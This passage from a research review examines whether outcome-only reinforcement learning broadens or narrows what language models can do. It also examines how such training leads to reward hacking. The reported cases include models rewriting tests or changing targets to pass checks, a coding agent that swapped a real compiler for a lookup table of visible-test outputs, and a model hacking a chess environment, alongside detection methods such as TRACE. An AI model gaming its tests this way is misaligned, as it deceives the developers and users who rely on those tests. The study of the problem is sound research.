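The repetition penalty raised the final pass@32 by 1.4 to 4.8 points without lowering pass@1. But in every row, stopping ordinary GRPO at its best checkpoint gave a higher pass@32 than finishing training with either the repetition penalty or the history bonus. The best checkpoint with the repetition penalty scored within about half a point of GRPO's best. The penalty seems mainly to slow a decline that a developer could also avoid by stopping sooner, although choosing the best checkpoint after seeing the scores makes early stopping look better than it is. The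 history bonus more clearly helps single attempts, raising the best pass@1 by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

Both methods depend on maths problems having few distinct answers (fewer than 50 per problem on average, even over many attempts). An agent that edits a codebase can leave it in far more states than that, and Song and colleagues tested only single-answer tasks.

### The pass@k crossover

The wider dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models with their starting models on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The starting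 models also already assigned a high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

Small differences in pass@*k* at large *k* are easy to overinterpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training Qwen3-14B, reports that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, and takes this as proof of sharpening. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would amount to one problem.

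Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, devised a stricter test that counts a crossover only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some small *k* and clearly behind at some larger *k* on the same problems. Of nine public models tested with token limits of 3k to 16k, one narrowly passed, and none passed after correction for multiple tests.

Token limits strongly affected whether a crossover appeared. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, showed no crossover at 8k tokens, an uncertain one at 16k and a clear one at 32k. At 8k, the limit cut off 31% of the starting model's responses but only 12% of the trained model's, which hid the starting model's advantage. The JetBrains experiment had the same problem at tight test budgets.

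Yang then tested four models at 32k tokens on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their starting model between 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss within 128 attempts. The most controlled evidence comes from four GRPO runs that began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind that model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by imitation stayed ahead of the starting model throughout.

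The crossover does occur in some small maths models, even though training improved average performance on hard problems. It occurs because training had opposite effects on problems that had looked equally difficult. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang traces the whole loss at large *k* to the 2% to 3% of solvable problems that collapsed like the second one. On these problems, more than 99% of rollouts ended normally, and they converged on the same wrong answer. Most of the problems stayed unsolved even when the model was given up to 4,096 tokens of the starting model's correct reasoning, so a bad first step doesn't fully explain the error.

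### Does training only sharpen what the model could already do?

Setlur and colleagues offer e3, a Qwen3-1.7B model they trained in stages, as a counterexample. The table compares it with its starting model on two competitions, AIME and HMMT.

| Test | Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Gain from 31 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Starting model | 35.5% | 65.2% | 29.7 |
| AIME 2025 | e3 | 43.8% | 67.2% | 23.4 |
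| HMMT 2025 | Starting model | 22.2% | 54.9% | 32.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | e3 | 24.7% | 56.1% | 31.4 |

The trained model is still ahead of the original at 32 attempts, although it gains less from extra attempts. But a 2-point lead on AIME 2025 is less than one problem out of 30, and Yang's controlled runs did not fall behind until around 200 attempts. The result shows that training does not have to reduce performance at 32 attempts, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve new problems.

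Setlur and Kumar try to reconcile the two sides. They accept that training mostly sharpens under three conditions: a cap below about 8,000 tokens, a narrow set of training problems, and a reward of only 0 or 1. They expect discovery when training teaches the model to chain skills it already has, such as guessing and checking. The starting model may almost never produce a long chain by chance.

This is plausible, but longer and broader training is not a guarantee. ProRL was one of the two small models that fell behind in Yang's 32k test, although its developers had presented it as evidence that prolonged training expands what a model can solve.

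*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested sharpening by making it the training goal. In one set of runs, models of 3 to 4 billion parameters were rewarded for responses to which the starting model assigned high probability, whether or not they were correct. Another set used the same training method but rewarded correct answers.

When rewarded for likely responses, Qwen2.5-3B reached 63.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, but fell to 19.6% by the end of training. With a reward for correct answers, it finished at 66.9%. The fall was partly because short responses tend to be the most likely. With response length held fixed, the final score was 60.0%. The reward for correct answers was also consistently better on AIME and HMMT.

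This rules out one version of the sharpening claim, that training merely makes a model more confident in what it already prefers. It doesn't rule out Yue and colleagues' version. Training could raise the probability of a correct answer from 5% to 60% when the starting model preferred a different one, but the starting model could still reach the correct answer with enough attempts. Mittal and colleagues mainly report single-attempt accuracy, which can't distinguish between training that makes new answers reachable and training that makes already reachable answers more likely.

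### Agents may be different

An agent has to get a whole series of actions right, which makes success by repeated sampling much harder. If a task takes 20 suitable actions in a row and the agent picks each one with a probability of 50%, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. No realistic number of attempts would produce the full sequence, even though each action is available to the agent. At 90%, it succeeds about once in eight attempts.

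Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in their GRPO-trained agents. On command-line tasks, the starting model assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own. But over a whole successful rollout, the differences added up, and the trained agent assigned its own rollout about *e*^228 times the probability that the starting model did. Some of this gap is expected, because any model tends to assign higher probability to text it generated.

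The trained agents also continued to outperform the untrained ones as the number of attempts grew. With eight attempts and the full turn limit, training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 48.3% to 59.0% on multi-turn programming and from 33.5% to 46.0% on database queries.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching. They then gave the trained and starting models 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions of each kind. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. Questions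 with two independent searches gave the same five-to-one split, so the two sets together are somewhat stronger evidence that training helped. On maths, which was not part of the training, both models solved 84.

The agent's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Imitation also had the opposite effect from the one in Yang's maths experiment, as an agent trained on example solutions to the same 200 questions solved 73 of the dependent-search questions, fewer than the starting model.

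The clearest case of an agent exceeding its starting model's limit required a change in how the agent explored. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof et al., 2026) used a set of coding problems, 69% of which the starting model solved at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best standard training method reached 64% with a single attempt and did not improve further, because problems the model never solved gave it nothing to learn from.

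Their own method has the agent write a short strategy before each action, and samples the strategy more randomly than the action. Sampling actions more randomly often changes little (a phone agent taps a different spot on the same button), whereas a new strategy leads the agent to do something different. During training, the agent sometimes also sees a failed strategy and any error messages, and has to propose another strategy. The method reached 73%.

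The reward still depended only on the final result, so an outcome-only reward does not in itself limit an agent to what its starting model can do. But these success rates are for the training problems, and feedback from failed attempts provides help that 2,048 separate attempts do not. Szot and colleagues also report better results on unseen tasks.

### When a right answer is only a lucky guess

Pass@k counts a correct final answer no matter how the model reached it. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be, using a set of probability problems with only about 30 different answers. The starting model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each, but a program that picked one of 30 answers at random would have a 98.7% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts.

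They propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given success rate τ, which they call Cover@τ. Writing that share as *G*(τ), pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of it:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At *k* = 128, about 96% of the weight falls on success rates below 2.5%, so pass@128 almost entirely measures whether a model can solve a problem occasionally. On five kinds of maths problem that differed from those in training, GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least 20% of the time from the starting model's 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%.

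Luck probably accounts for some of the crossover in maths but not all of it, and how much is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used a second language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and found that starting models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. But Yue and colleagues had checked solutions by hand and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems. These samples are small, but the starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible.

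### Choosing among the attempts

When a reliable check, such as a proof checker or a thorough set of tests, can pick out a correct attempt, less variety among attempts means some solutions are missed. Even then, the trained model is usually the better choice for the first ten or so attempts. With hundreds of attempts available, it may make sense to give some to the starting model. If training has made the model settle on a wrong answer to a problem that the starting model solves 1% of the time, 128 attempts by the starting model have a 72% chance of success, while the trained model will almost certainly keep failing. Extra attempts are riskier when the test is flawed, because they also give wrong solutions more chances to pass.

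When answers can't be checked, the usual method is a majority vote, in which rare correct answers help very little. The model that solves each problem 30% of the time wins the vote only if no single wrong answer appears more often than the correct one. Yang found that the wrong answer a trained model gives repeatedly is often the one its starting model already gave most frequently, so a vote among the starting model's attempts would often have failed too. The trained model's errors may be harder to notice, though, because a user who sees 64 attempts agree has good reason to think the answer is right.

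Voting also requires answers that match, and two correct code patches rarely do. Without a reliable test, a developer of coding agents must therefore use another model to choose among patches, and a higher pass@k helps only to the extent that that model can distinguish good patches from bad ones.

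## Do final-answer rewards teach shortcuts?

Outcome-only training can teach a model to take shortcuts if the model sometimes produces something other than a real solution during training and the check accepts it. The evidence comes from experiments that vary the training, mostly on open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Some models went from almost never cheating to cheating nearly every time.

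### How a shortcut takes over

Suppose that, on one kind of problem, a coding model edits the test file in 1% of rollouts so that any answer passes. In the other 99%, it tries to solve the problem honestly and succeeds 30% of the time. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, its average reward *J* is 0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307.

The formula for competing correct methods, *p*(*r* − *J*), applies here too. One training step of size 1 raises the model's score for editing the file by 0.01 × (1 − 0.307), or about 0.007, and lowers its score for honest work by the same amount. The change is small because the model rarely edits the file. Once the model does so in half of its rollouts, the change is 0.175, 25 times as large. A shortcut can therefore spread slowly for a long time and then become common quickly.

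Final-answer rewards don't push a model toward a shortcut if it never tries the shortcut or if honest work always succeeds. The risk is greatest on problems the model usually fails.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports such a late takeover. In each task, the model sees descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and must give a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak checker applies the answer only to the trains in the task, so it also accepts a list of which trains go east. A strict checker renames the trains and cars first, so a list fails but a real rule still works.

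In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open reasoning model, one with a weak checker and one with a strict checker, and kept everything else the same. For about 250 steps, the copy trained with the weak checker improved on both checks. Then its weak-checker score kept rising while its strict-checker score levelled off, and by step 500 the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The copy trained with the strict checker showed almost no gap. Each condition had only one run, but the gap is large.

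### A few bad examples before reinforcement learning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the Countdown number game with two program files. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the model's expression, and the other tests the expression. The model can edit both, so it can solve the problem, change the target to something easy, or rewrite the test so it always passes.

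The model was rewarded for passing the test, with a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers also checked each expression against the original problem but did not use that score in training. They counted a rollout as a hack if it passed the test but failed this check.

They first applied GRPO directly to eight models. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although they could have edited the files at any time.

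The researchers then added a common preliminary step, training the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer.

After imitating these solutions, the models still hardly ever hacked, but most began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking more than 96% of the time, and their success on the real problem fell as they hacked more. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout.

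The bad examples caused the hacking, not imitation in general. When the researchers removed the hacks from the data and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems without hacking.

In sets of 2,000 examples, raising the share of hacks from 5% to 10% or 20% also made three smaller models start hacking sooner. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% when hacks made up 5% of the examples, and at roughly 50% when they made up 10% or 20%.

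Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also seems to have learned a particular hack from the examples. It almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking on its own, always changed the target instead. These are different models, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Spread to other coding tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then tested the hacking models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed the models up to three test cases per problem and hid the rest. They used another language model to judge whether each solution that passed the visible tests was a cheat, such as code that returned the expected answers without computing them.

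For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of cheating solutions rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after imitation and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. The judge's verdicts agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. On harder problems from the website LeetCode, the rates were lower but followed a similar pattern.

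None of these models had practised copying expected answers into a solution, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than a single trick. A test of penalties supports this. When the researchers reduced the reward for hacks in Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate also fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

Even with the largest penalty, a hack still earned 0.25 points while an honest failure earned nothing, so honest work earned more on average only where the model succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Telling the model not to touch the tests was worse because, although it suppressed hacking, the strictest wording also reduced honest success to zero.

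A model may also switch to another loophole when one is closed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models trained on flawed rewards exploited the remaining gaps when researchers blocked the known ones. Training on the true reward suppressed hacking, but the hacking resumed quickly when the flawed reward was restored.

A checker's error rate before training does not reliably predict how much damage its errors will do. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with checkers that made systematic errors. Learning slowed, levelled off early or collapsed, and the initial error rate did not fully explain which of these happened. We would expect this from the file-editing example, because a checker that misjudges 1% of rollouts at first can end up misjudging most of them.

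### Small tests and slow programs

Ordinary programming tests can have unintended loopholes. A program that compares every pair of numbers in a list makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 numbers, which takes no noticeable time, but about 500 billion for a million numbers. If training uses only small inputs, this brute-force program earns the same reward as an efficient one.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on competitive programming problems, rewarding each for passing all tests with inputs below a certain length. The limits ranged from 100 to 1,000,000, and one version had to pass every test. They then evaluated all the models on new problems with the full tests. They ran the experiment with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and at the larger size they also tried models that could run Python or work in a terminal.

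Models trained on small inputs more often took the shortcut of writing programs that worked on inputs of that size but ran out of time or memory on larger ones.

Stricter tests did not raise the share of hard problems solved, because wrong answers increased about as much as slow programs decreased. The 32-billion-parameter models showed this trade-off only on hard problems, while the 7-billion-parameter models also showed it on medium ones. Near the limit of its ability, a model often has no solution that is both correct and efficient, so stricter tests discourage slow programs without teaching it to write fast, correct ones.

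A program that times out may also contain a bug. When the researchers allowed 100 times as much time, only 16% to 40% of the programs that had timed out passed all the tests. After further checks, they reclassified 5% to 32% of the original time and memory failures as wrong answers, but the trade-off remained.

They also reduced the habit without more training. They calculated the difference in weights between a model trained on small inputs and one trained on strict tests, then moved the strict model's weights further in the same direction. On 141 problems that both versions solved, the adjusted model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. Moving the weights too far produced more wrong answers and unusable output.

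The total number of problems solved stayed nearly constant across the range of adjustments, but 47% of hard problems were solved at some settings and not others. Dividing 250 attempts among five versions of the model solved 3.3% more problems than giving them all to the best single version, although the researchers chose those five using the same test problems.

### Detecting a shortcut from forced early answers

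These experiments could count shortcuts because the researchers had a better check than the one used in training. Developers often have only the model's written reasoning, which may look sound even when the model reached its answer another way. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test called TRACE (unrelated to the 2026 TRACE paper on finer-grained rewards). The test relies on the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task, so a model using one can give its answer early.

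1. The model writes its full reasoning and answer.
2. A program cuts the reasoning at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75%.
3. At each cut, budget forcing makes the model answer immediately. For maths, the program samples five answers.
4. It averages the training reward for those answers and plots it against the fraction of reasoning kept.
5. The TRACE score is the area under that curve.

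The table applies this to three invented responses, joining the points with straight lines.

| Response | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out a hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| Recalls an easy fact | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the averages of neighbouring points are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying their sum by the spacing of 0.25 gives 0.275.

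TRACE flags any response that scores above the starting model's average. If that average were 0.35, TRACE would correctly flag the leaked answer but also flag the easy fact.

To test the method, the researchers planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks. In some maths problems, they disguised the correct answer as a problem number. In others, they made the checker accept any negative number. They labelled a response to a hinted problem as a hack if the model answered correctly when the hint was correct but incorrectly when it was false.

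F1 reaches 1 only if a detector catches every hack and raises no false alarms. TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in maths for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the maths training problems contained a hint. Response length did not help detect hacking, because it changed in much the same way whether or not the model was hacking.

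The researchers also made the leaked answer harder to use by writing it as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. Models took longer to learn the shortcut when the calculation had more steps, but all eventually earned close to the maximum reward. They had to write out the extra arithmetic in their reasoning, which made the shortcut easier to detect for the 72-billion-parameter model that read it.

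TRACE did less well in a later comparison. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRACE had an F1 of about 0.6 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions. On maths, its F1 was at most 0.53 early in training, when a warning would be most useful. The paper's own method groups responses by how training on each one would change the model's weights. This method scored about 0.8 on code and logic, but someone has to inspect 16 responses from each group. The two papers share an author, and the later one promotes a rival method.

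### When the hint disappears

TRACE needs the training reward to score each forced answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how concentrated the model's word probabilities are when it is forced to begin its answer. If one or two options already have most of the probability early in the reasoning, the model has probably committed to an answer.

In one study, researchers used GRPO to train models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, either on problems with disguised hints or with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers, such as any multiple of 5 in maths. Confidence tended to be high early in responses that used these shortcuts and to rise more gradually in those that didn't.

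The hint-trained maths model earned a high reward during training but failed when the researchers removed the hint or replaced it with a misleading one. Its failure without a hint is the evidence that it had not learned the maths. Failing with a misleading hint shows only that the model follows hints, which it might do even if it could solve the problem without one.

Measuring confidence this way was about as accurate as TRACE on maths and somewhat more accurate on code, and took roughly a tenth of the time or less. The researchers tuned both methods' thresholds on labelled examples, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have.

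Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, tried a similar test without any training. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 school-level maths problems, with and without the answer as a hint in the prompt. They measured how far through its reasoning the model was when four out of five forced early answers matched its own final answer. The median was 73% without the hint and 3% with it. But the hint was still in the prompt when the model had to answer early, so a large difference is unsurprising. On some easy problems, the model committed to an answer early with or without the hint.

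### Early commitment can be honest competence

A model may answer early because it already knows the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer before they had finished reasoning, on two tests with no planted shortcuts. Both models are much larger than those in the shortcut experiments. On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the early answers were highly accurate from the start. On the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose gradually as the models reasoned.

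They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probes could predict answers to MMLU questions earlier in larger models. A stronger model could therefore get a higher TRACE score simply because it knows more.

Probe results call for more caution than forced answers. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested a probe just before a model mentioned a wrong option in its reasoning. The probe identified the option the model was about to mention 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With another model and task, the final answer was easier to identify than the upcoming option. A successful probe therefore does not by itself show that a model has settled on a final answer.

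Outcome-only training can also make a model's answers depend less on its reasoning, without any obvious cheating. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut off its reasoning at successive points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the effect shrank with training.

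They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where its reasoning had become both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, scoring about 5 percentage points higher on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning scored 18 points higher.

The model had often learned to do without its written reasoning, but better reasoning could still have helped. On eight tasks where the written reasoning had stopped mattering, the researchers trained the model on worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With enough of these explanations, accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The explanations could have taught the model new methods as well as better habits.

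### Three explanations for a flat accuracy curve

A trained model's accuracy may stop rising as its test-time compute budget grows because the task is easy for it, because it has learned to keep its reasoning short, or because it is using a shortcut. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Easy task | Learned length habit | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the starting model the same large budget | It does not overtake the trained model | It keeps improving and overtakes | Either is possible |
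| Force answers partway through the reasoning | Correct early | Correct mainly near the end | High reward early, if the shortcut takes little work |
| Remove what the shortcut relies on | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls |

If a trained model stops improving with more test-time compute, comparing it with the starting model can show whether the task is easy or training taught a length habit. In the JetBrains experiment, the starting model kept improving on AIME after the trained model levelled off, so longer reasoning still helped on those problems. The comparison must include every problem at every budget because, as *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out, the responses still running at a large budget are mostly for harder problems. If both models level off at low accuracy, the task may be too hard for either.

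To tell whether a model found a task easy or took a shortcut, researchers have to change whatever the shortcut might depend on. They can remove a hint, rename the objects in a puzzle, use larger inputs or apply a stricter check. Forcing the model to answer early doesn't help, because it will answer early whether it solves the task easily or copies the answer. Researchers should also run the changed test on the model as it was before training. A false hint can mislead a model that never trained on hints, so only a larger drop in the trained model's score points to a shortcut learned in training.

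Forcing a model to answer early is a better way to tell a length habit from a shortcut. A model that has learned to reason briefly should still need most of its short reasoning to reach the answer, while one that copies an answer should need almost none. No one has run this comparison on models trained under a tight cap. A shortcut is already unlikely in the JetBrains case, because the trained models also did better at tight budgets on new maths problems and on science and programming questions.

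Forced answers can miss shortcuts that take effort, though. A model may reason at length before writing a brute-force program, so its TRACE score could look normal. Running the program on a larger input would still reveal the shortcut.

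## Does more compute lead agents to exploit the tests that score them?

More attempts and longer runs give an agent more chances to pass a test without doing the task. Whether exploits also make up a larger share of its successes depends on how hard the task is and how the developer chooses among the results. Coding agents often write programs that pass the tests they can see and fail similar hidden ones, but much of that failure probably comes from lack of ability. The newest commercial models rarely cheat in some tests designed to detect cheating, though their cheating rates vary widely between tests.

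### How exploits add up over many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a coding task has a 1% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 0.5% chance of passing by exploiting them. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. But on average, exploits make up one third of the passes whether the agent makes 10 attempts or 10,000, because honest passes and exploits both increase in proportion to the number of attempts.

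Harder tasks raise the share of passes that are exploits. If honest success falls to 0.1% and the exploit rate stays at 0.5%, five out of six passes are exploits. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts an extreme case from 2025. Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were, and OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. It never won a normal game, so all its wins were exploits.

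Choosing programs by score can also raise the share that are exploits. Suppose legitimate programs never pass more than 90% of the tests, while an exploit passes 97%. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring program will then keep an exploit whenever the attempts include one, which happens 39% of the time with 100 attempts and 92% of the time with 500.

The share of passes that are exploits can rise with the number of attempts even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an agent stops at its first pass. Its honest success rate per attempt is 10% on half the tasks and 0.1% on the other half, and its exploit rate per attempt is 0.5% on all of them. With one attempt per task, 9% of passes are exploits. With up to 100 attempts, 29% are, because the agent soon passes the easy tasks and spends the rest of its attempts on hard ones. A rising share of exploits is therefore weak evidence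 that longer runs make an agent more inclined to cheat.

These calculations treat attempts as independent. But an agent that finds an exploit during a long run can reuse it and build on it, so one discovery may affect everything the agent does afterward.

### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of this problem in long coding tasks. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, a set of tests the agent can run as often as it likes, and a second set it never sees. The average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

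The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests check combinations of features. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping rows. A hidden test might check joining two tables and grouping the result by a column from one of them. According to the specification, users will combine features in this way. Each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

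Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap of a program *c* as the difference between the shares of visible and hidden tests it passes:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

A program that passes all the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

One study covered about 2,000 runs from three coding agents: Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running several other models. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely.

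The worst gap between visible and hidden test scores was much larger on bigger tasks. It was 21 points among tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

In the paper's abstract, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and specifies that this is the growth in the 90th percentile gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The typical gap also grows. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some of the large tasks also have few hidden tests. The SQL database task has 11, so missing one can widen the gap by about 9 points.

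### Three ways to search for a better program

The agents did not write each program in one go. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and decided which version to work on next. Zhao and colleagues compared three of these search strategies:

- Linear improves the latest version each time and submits the last one.
- Autoresearch also works along a single chain, but keeps the version with the best visible score.
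- AIDE, which some of the same researchers developed, builds a tree of versions. At each step, it picks a promising one and drafts, debugs or improves a program from there.

Linear, AIDE and Autoresearch all failed to reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE and did better on the hidden tests with Linear and Autoresearch. Autoresearch was not consistently worse than Linear, as it should have been if keeping the best visible score always favoured exploits.

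The average gap for the middle half of runs did not fall to zero at any search step. For Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly low and rose late in the search. The 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often increased. Autoresearch's average was flatter than that of the other two strategies.

This is the closest SpecBench comes to showing what extra test-time compute does, but the evidence is ambiguous. A program that fails every test has no gap between its visible and hidden scores, so the gap can grow simply because the program has started to work. Suppose the visible score rises from 20% to 100% while the hidden score rises from 10% to 60%. The gap quadruples from 10 points to 40, but the program is much better. A developer deciding whether to pay for more steps needs to know whether the hidden score is still rising, which the gap alone does not show.

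In one run, the search did replace real work with an exploit. On the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the correct outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each input in that table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

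With fewer steps, this run could have ended with a mediocre compiler that worked. The extra steps gave the agent time to find the exploit, and the better program was then discarded because it scored lower.

### Is the gap gaming or inability?

The lookup table is a clear exploit, but such cases are rare in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues classified the programs, far more failed because their features did not work together or they mishandled unusual inputs. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns from a join. The researchers write that this was not deliberate reward hacking.

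An agent may write such a program because it cannot build anything better. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if the gap mostly measures ability. The definition of the gap makes this pattern almost inevitable, because when nearly every model passes the visible tests, *s*_val is close to 1 and the gap is close to 1 − *s*_test, the share of hidden tests the program fails. Ranking models by their gap is then nearly the same as ranking them by how well they program.

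In another experiment, agents could see some tests that combined features, which was meant to separate the two explanations. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do at least some of this work once it had a reason to, though the drop amounts to only about three hidden tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, and the agents were probably failing those because they were hard.

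A compiler that was never optimised for SpecBench gives further reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. This 14.5-point gap arose mostly because it accepted invalid programs, and Zhao and colleagues count it as reward hacking too. But the agent was not working towards the visible tests, so it cannot have been gaming them. The tests it did use never checked whether the compiler rejected invalid programs, and an honest programmer could easily have made the same mistake.

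Better tests or a different reward may help if the agent can build the right program but takes a shortcut, but they won't help if it can't build the program. The distinction may not matter much to a user who relies on the visible tests, since the program fails either way.

A language model judge may be better than hidden tests at detecting deliberate exploits. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents shorter programming problems that made it easy to cheat by editing the test files or hard-coding the expected answers. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little.

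SpecBench also does not vary how models are trained. It tests already-trained models that differ in size, data and much else, so it can show that agents write programs that fit the visible tests too closely, but not that outcome-only rewards caused this.

### Speed-ups that disappear in use

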